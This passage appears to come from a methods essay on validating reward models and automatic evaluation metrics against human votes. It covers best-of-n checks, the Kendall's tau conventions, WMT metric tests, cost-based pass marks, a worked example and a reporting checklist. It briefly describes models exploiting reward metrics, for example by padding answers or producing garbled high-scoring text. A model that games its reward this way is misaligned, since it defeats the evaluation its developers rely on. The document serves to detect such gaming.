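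Best-of-n can also preview the effects of training with less compute, but training can push much further. A training run that reached a KL divergence of 10 from the original model would go as far as picking the best of about 60,000 answers. A metric that holds up at n = 64 may therefore still fail in training, so the tester should also collect votes on checkpoints during the run. Voters can compare each checkpoint with both the original model and the previous checkpoint. If the metric's score keeps rising while people stop preferring the newer checkpoint, the developer should stop there or go back to an earlier one.

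At each stage it also helps to measure the metric's accuracy again on pairs of answers written by the new checkpoint. About 350 pairs from each of the old and new models are enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. Some decline is normal, because a trained model's answers may be more alike and so harder to tell apart. The tester can allow for this by collecting several votes on some pairs and checking whether people also agree less often.

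Increasing answer length is a useful early warning that a model is exploiting the metric. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a small reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while a reward model about ten times larger kept lengths much more stable. It also helps to read some of the highest-scoring answers in full, because automatic benchmarks have given high scores to answers with no merit. Gehrmann recounts, for example, that language models trained on word-overlap metrics produced garbled text that scored highly.

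A developer who scores 20 finished checkpoints and releases the highest-scoring one is also doing best-of-20 selection. As with the private versions on Arena, luck will make the winner's score too high on average. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the effect of this luck, but if the metric favours something people dislike, the new score will contain the same mistake, which only human votes on the winner can reveal.

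A good result applies only to the model, prompts and amount of optimisation tested. Malik and colleagues' finding about reward models built from a different starting model shows that changing the model alone can break a metric that worked before. The tester should therefore repeat a small version of the check whenever the developer changes the base model, the training prompts or the metric. The new votes can also improve the metric, as long as the tester evaluates it on them before anyone trains on them.

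## Setting the standard a new metric must meet

Someone who has run all these checks still has to decide whether the dozen results are good enough. Search researchers often decide by comparing a correlation with a fixed number. Translation researchers hold a yearly test, and researchers in a few recent studies announced their pass marks in advance. All three practices are useful, but none provides a pass mark that suits every use of a metric.

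### The 0.9 convention

Information retrieval researchers treat two rankings of systems as equivalent if their Kendall's tau is at least 0.9, and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8. A tau of 0.9 means that the rankings agree on 95% of pairs of systems. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, traces both thresholds to work by Voorhees. According to Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, researchers who propose a cheaper way to evaluate systems usually aim for a tau of 0.9 and consider their method good if it reaches that value.

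The 0.9 threshold probably comes from the mean tau of 0.938 that NIST's *Consistency* gives for rankings based on different assessors' judgments. A method that reaches 0.9 changes the ranking only slightly more than a new assessor would. This reasoning is sensible, but the threshold it supports depends on the task. For question answering, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean of 0.963, which would justify a higher threshold.

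Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) found in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. Besides the effect of widely spread scores, Ferro mentions that tau may change with a different set of topics. One group labelled documents as relevant at random and still got correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 with the real ranking.

Yilmaz and colleagues show that an overall tau near 0.9 can hide large errors among the best systems. They re-ranked the systems from one TREC conference using a pool of only the top six documents from each system. The new ranking had a tau of 0.898 with the original, just short of the conventional 0.9, but only 0.156 among the ten best systems. With a pool of only the top document from each system, tau was 0.733 overall and −0.378 among the ten best, which means those ten were closer to the reverse of their original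 order than to the original order.

Ferro's own experiments suggest that tau is more useful for comparing two metrics on the same models than for comparing one metric with a fixed number. Ferro compared eight search measures on seven TREC collections, using a large set of systems built from combinations of standard components. Removing the weakest systems changed the correlations but added little information about which measures resembled each other.

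### A yearly test with new human ratings

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests automatic translation metrics every year. Research groups submit translations of new texts, and people rate a sample of the translations. Metric developers receive the texts and translations and submit their metrics' scores, which the organisers compare with the human ratings. In 2026 the developers had ten days, from 23 July to 2 August (WMT, 2026). Because the ratings are new, nobody can have trained a metric on them.

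Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each pair. To compare rankings of systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which also checks whether a metric is as certain as people are. For each pair of systems, the organisers calculate a p-value for the first system being better, once from human ratings and once from the metric. The metric's score for the pair is

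1 − |p from people − p from the metric|,

and its final score is the average over all pairs.

Suppose human ratings barely separate two systems, with a p-value of 0.40. Under soft pairwise accuracy, a metric that slightly favors the system people rated lower, with a p-value of 0.55, scores 0.85. A second metric favors the same system as people do, but its p-value of 0.01 implies far more certainty than the human ratings support, so it scores only 0.61. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give the first metric 0 and the second 1. In 2025 the two methods ranked metrics similarly, but soft pairwise accuracy sorted them into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

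The organisers also include "sentinel" metrics, which lack information needed to judge translations properly. One scores the translation without access to the original text. If a sentinel scores well, the test is too easy or rewards something irrelevant. On language pairs with reference translations, GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems (0.849), but it scored 0.489 on individual passages, slightly below this sentinel's 0.494. Someone validating a preference metric could build a similar sentinel that scores the answer without access to the prompt.

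A metric's results can change a lot from one year to the next. Trained metrics had recently done well on individual passages, but in 2025 three older baselines beat them, including chrF, which just counts matching sequences of characters. Lavie and colleagues don't know why, though the texts were longer and harder than before and covered more languages. A developer who relied on the previous year's results would have chosen the wrong metric for these texts.

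Results also depend on whether developers tuned their translation systems to the metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out such systems, the score of COMET-22, a trained metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. WMT's organisers publish an automatic ranking before the human ratings are ready, then replace it with the human ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose among several translations.

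WMT also invites researchers, called Breakers, to write examples they expect metrics to get wrong. The organisers mix these with the ordinary test data. For preference metrics, Breakers could write answers that are padded, flattering, or confident but false.

### Why the pass mark has to vary

A tau of 0.9 is sometimes out of reach even for a perfect metric, because the human ranking contains errors too. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results and the True System Performance*, show how to estimate the tau between an observed ranking and the true one. If p is the chance that a pair's true order is the opposite of the observed one, then

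expected tau = 1 − 2 × (sum of p over all pairs) / (number of pairs).

For votes, p comes from the gap between two ratings and the standard error of that gap. In simulated search experiments with 50 topics, Urbano and Marrero's estimates were off by about 0.035 on average and tended to be slightly too high.

Suppose ten models are spaced 7 rating points apart, the average gap in the top ten of the public Arena example, and people cast 6,300 votes, or 140 on each of the 45 pairs. The standard error of a gap is about 13 points, so any two neighbours have a 30% chance of coming out in the wrong order. The expected tau between the human ranking and the true order is 0.81, so even a perfect metric would score only about 0.81 against the human ranking. Raising the expected tau to 0.9 would take about 15,400 votes. If the models were 20 points apart, 6,300 votes would give an expected tau of 0.97.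 A tester can avoid most of this problem by counting only the pairs whose order is clear from the votes.

The choice of models matters as much as the number of votes. Balog and colleagues tested an AI judge of search results on a 2020 collection. On six artificial systems, made by adding errors to the best possible ordering of results, the judge's ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.867 with the human ranking. When the researchers added real systems, tau was 0.143.

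The pass mark should also depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose a laboratory uses a metric to decide which ideas for improving a model deserve a human test. A bad idea that gets through costs one unnecessary test, but the laboratory loses a good idea that the metric rejects. Rejecting ideas without a test pays off if

share of good ideas among those rejected < cost of a test / value of a good idea.

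If a good idea is worth ten tests, the metric can be wrong about up to 10% of the ideas it rejects. If it is worth 50 tests, the limit is 2%.

Announcing the pass mark in advance stops researchers from lowering it after a disappointing result, though the mark may still be the wrong one. Han and Kim also fixed their judging prompt and analysis code beforehand, and they disclosed two later changes to the plan. Their hypothesis about rankings failed. Anyone testing a new metric can take the same steps at no cost.

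### A standard for three uses

Balog and colleagues argue that an AI judge's scores are too noisy and possibly too biased to replace people, but can help identify which systems are worth evaluating with people. Such screening is the least demanding of the three uses in the table. Each pass mark is labelled as a convention or a calculation.

| | Screening ideas | Publishing a ranking | Choosing or training a deployed model |
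|---|---|---|---|
| Required checks | Agreement with votes on varied models; comparison with a free test | Also close pairs, new prompts, a second judge or retrained copy, and leaving out a model family | Close pairs; single answers in each subject; votes on answers the metric selects and on training checkpoints; an outcome study |
| Evidence to report | How often votes contradict the metric's significant differences | Number of pairs right, overall and among close models; effect of each other check | Accuracy by subject; human win rate as selection gets stronger; what users achieve |
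| Pass mark | Wrong rejections below the limit set by costs, such as 10% (calculation); fewer than with a free test (calculation) | 95% of pairs that votes separate (convention); better than chance on close pairs (calculation); tau of 0.9 between halves of the prompt set (convention); leaving out a family shifts its scores by less than the smallest significant gap (calculation) | Better than chance on close pairs and in every subject (calculation); selected answers reliably beat those from weaker selection (calculation); outcome study rules out a loss larger than a limit fixed in advance (the limit is a judgment, the sample size a calculation) |
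| Revalidate when | A new generation of models arrives, or people like too many rejected ideas | The judge, its instructions or the prompts change; a new company joins; the top models get closer; a year passes (convention) | The base model, training prompts, metric or amount of optimisation changes; scores rise but votes don't |

The 95% mark is equivalent to the old threshold of 0.9 for tau, but it applies only to pairs where people have a clear preference. By convention, a metric does better than chance if coin tossing would do at least as well less than 5% of the time. With eight close pairs, the metric must get at least seven right, which would happen 3.5% of the time with coin tossing. The true probability is somewhat different because the pairs share models, so more pairs would be better.

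The standard for deployment differs from the one for rankings in more than strictness. In the earlier experiment, which trained nine models with different reward models, accuracy on single answers predicted the results better than tau did. A developer who only wants to train a model can therefore ignore a metric's overall tau, but not a subject in which its accuracy is no better than chance.

Gehrmann describes a translation metric, BLEURT, that went through these stages in a sensible order. Researchers introduced it in 2020, tested it at WMT and then studied it as a reward model. Gehrmann also points out that a reward model reflects the policies of the organisation that built it, such as which requests a model should refuse. A developer who uses another organisation's reward model therefore has to check it against their own users' votes.

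Publishing a metric is also a reason to revalidate it, because developers can then build systems to exploit it. Balog and colleagues cite a system built for this purpose that came fifth at TREC under automatic judging and 28th under human judging. They also describe how Microsoft has used language models to label Bing search results since late 2022, while regularly checking the labels against those of trained assessors. Small, regular checks like these can catch problems that a list of triggers for revalidation would miss.

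### A worked validation

Suppose a laboratory has built a reward model called Tally and wants to validate it with 8,000 human votes and ten candidate models, A to J. It uses 6,300 votes to rank the models, 1,000 to compare individual answers (five votes on each of 200 pairs) and 700 to judge answers that Tally selects. Tally compares the models' answers to 1,000 prompts, and the laboratory converts the results into ratings.

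| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from votes | 1180 | 1160 | 1140 | 1120 | 1100 | 1080 | 1060 | 1040 | 1020 | 1000 |
| Rating from Tally | 1120 | 1180 | 1170 | 1160 | 1060 | 1070 | 1080 | 1000 | 1020 | 1010 |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.84, which looks respectable. Kendall's tau is 0.64, because Tally orders 37 of the 45 pairs as the voters did and reverses the other eight.

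The votes separate models that are at least 26 points apart, which covers 36 of the 45 pairs. Tally's ratings are more precise, and the gap between two of them has a standard error of about 10 points. After Tukey's correction for multiple comparisons, that gap must be at least about 32 points to be significant. Tally also separates 36 pairs, though not exactly the same ones.

| Check | Tally's result | Pass mark | Verdict |
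|---|---|---|---|
| Significant differences that votes contradict | 3 of 36 (8%); free format test, 5 of 30 (17%) | Below 10% and better than the free test | Passes for screening |
| Pairs that votes separate | 32 of 36 right (89%) | 95% | Fails for publishing |
| Close pairs that votes separate (40 points apart) | 5 of 8 right | 7 of 8 | Fails for publishing and deployment |
| Tau between halves of the prompt set | 0.88 | 0.9 | Narrowly fails for publishing |
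| Leaving out one company's votes | Its models lose 35 points | Less than 32 points | Fails for publishing |
| Single answers by subject | 75% right overall; coding, 27 of 50 | 32 of 50 in each subject | Fails for deployment |
| Best of 16 answers against one random answer | People prefer the best of 16 in 62% of votes (57–67%) | Whole interval above 50% | Passes |
| Best of 64 against best of 16 | People prefer the best of 64 in 45% of votes (40–50%) | Whole interval above 50% | Fails |
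| Outcome study | Not done | Required | Fails for deployment |

The laboratory can use Tally to screen ideas. If it rejected the lower-scoring model whenever Tally found a significant difference, it would be wrong 8% of the time, rejecting the model people preferred. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three mistakes, so the laboratory should have people test a random tenth of the ideas it rejects using Tally.

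All three mistakes involve model A, which people like best and Tally ranks fourth. Tally may underrate A because its training data included few votes on models from A's company. In the leave-out test, the laboratory retrained Tally without the votes on one company's models, and those models lost 35 points more than when it removed the same number of votes at random. If missing votes are the cause, running more prompts wouldn't fix the problem.

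Tally isn't good enough for close comparisons. It gets five of eight close pairs right, and tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. If the models are grouped into three tiers, A to D, E to G and H to J, Tally correctly orders all 33 pairs from different tiers. The laboratory chose those tiers after seeing the votes, so it would have to test them on new models before publishing them.

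Tally's answer-level accuracy of 75% is better than it looks, because the noise ceiling for five-vote majorities is 84% if people typically split 70 to 30. But 75% is an average, and on coding Tally does little better than guessing. The laboratory could let Tally pick the best of 16 answers in other subjects if an outcome study supports it, but shouldn't use Tally to train a model that writes code.

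### Spending the votes on the models instead

For these ten models, the laboratory would have done better to ignore Tally. If people had cast all 8,000 votes on pairs of models, the resulting ranking would have an expected tau of 0.98 with the true one. The 6,300 validation votes alone give an expected tau of 0.97, so the laboratory has a much better ranking than Tally's before it runs Tally.

When the models are 20 points apart, only about 250 votes, or fewer than six per pair, would be enough to produce a mediocre human ranking with an expected tau of 0.64, the same as Tally's. Each model would take part in about 50 of those votes. If the models were 7 points apart, matching that tau would take about eight times as many votes, but Tally would probably do worse on such models too.

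A metric becomes worthwhile when the laboratory has many more models to test. If it takes about 50 votes to place a new model as accurately as Tally does, the 8,000 votes used for validation would cover 160 new models, so the metric saves votes only after it has scored that many. The metric is also much faster than voting. A laboratory that wants to compare checkpoints every hour can't wait for people to vote on each one.

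### Does full validation remove the saving?

A developer who wants to compare ten models once should ask people directly. So should a developer whose models change so much that each validation of the metric is out of date after a few dozen comparisons. If the models are at least as good as the judge, the proof mentioned earlier may also mean that the metric can save at most half of the human labels.

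Few uses need the full 8,000 votes. To validate a metric for screening, 30 votes on each pair of models, or 1,350 in total, would separate models about 56 points apart. Screening 27 new models with the metric would save as many votes as the validation used. Using people instead of a metric in training would be too expensive. Each reward model in the experiment with nine trained models scored 128,000 answers, so collecting a few thousand votes to check whether training on the metric does harm would be a small addition.

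### Does the standard favour rich laboratories?

At one minute per vote and $20 an hour, 1,350 votes cost $450 and 8,000 cost about $2,700, and most research groups could afford either. Expert votes cost much more. At the rate Hwang and colleagues paid for comparing research reports, 1,350 votes would cost about $11,000. An outcome study with hundreds of people would cost even more, so the objection has some force for specialised subjects and for deployment.

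Sharing human data would help. At WMT in 2025, one set of human ratings served all 48 metrics, so no team had to pay for its own. In 2026 WMT also let teams with little computing power focus on eight of the 21 language pairs. But someone still has to pay the raters, and the organisers dropped English–Korean because they couldn't get human ratings for it. A similar yearly test for preference metrics would need new votes on current models, which public sites such as Arena are well placed to supply.

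Dropping the standard wouldn't help small laboratories much. A rich laboratory can try 20 versions of a metric and publish the one that happens to correlate best with the votes. Requiring laboratories to set pass marks in advance and test on new votes would make that harder. A small laboratory that can't afford every check can still publish its metric as a screening tool and say which checks it hasn't done.

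### Reporting checklist

A report on a new metric should fit these points on one page, with details elsewhere:

1. The intended use, and the smallest difference between models that the metric has to detect.
2. The exact version of the metric or judge, its instructions and settings, the prompts, and the method for combining scores.
3. Each pass mark, the reason for it, the date it was fixed and any later change.
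4. Who voted, when and on which prompts, with the number of votes per pair of models and the rule for ties.
5. How often people agree with each other, and the expected tau between the human ranking and the true one.
6. Accuracy on single answers, overall and in the weakest subject.
7. The models compared, and the number of pairs ordered correctly, both among all pairs that votes separate and among close ones.
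8. The same results for a free test and the best existing metric, on the same models and votes.
9. The share of pairs that the metric separates, the significance test, the number of prompts, and the share that remains after correcting for answer length.
10. Results with new prompts and with a different judge or a retrained copy.
11. The share of data missing or discarded, the reason, and the results with that data included.
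12. The effect of leaving out each model family.
13. For selection or training, human votes on the answers the metric favours, up to the amount of optimisation planned.
14. What users achieved with the models, or a statement that nobody has tested this.
15. Any checks that the metric failed or the developer skipped, and what will trigger the next validation.
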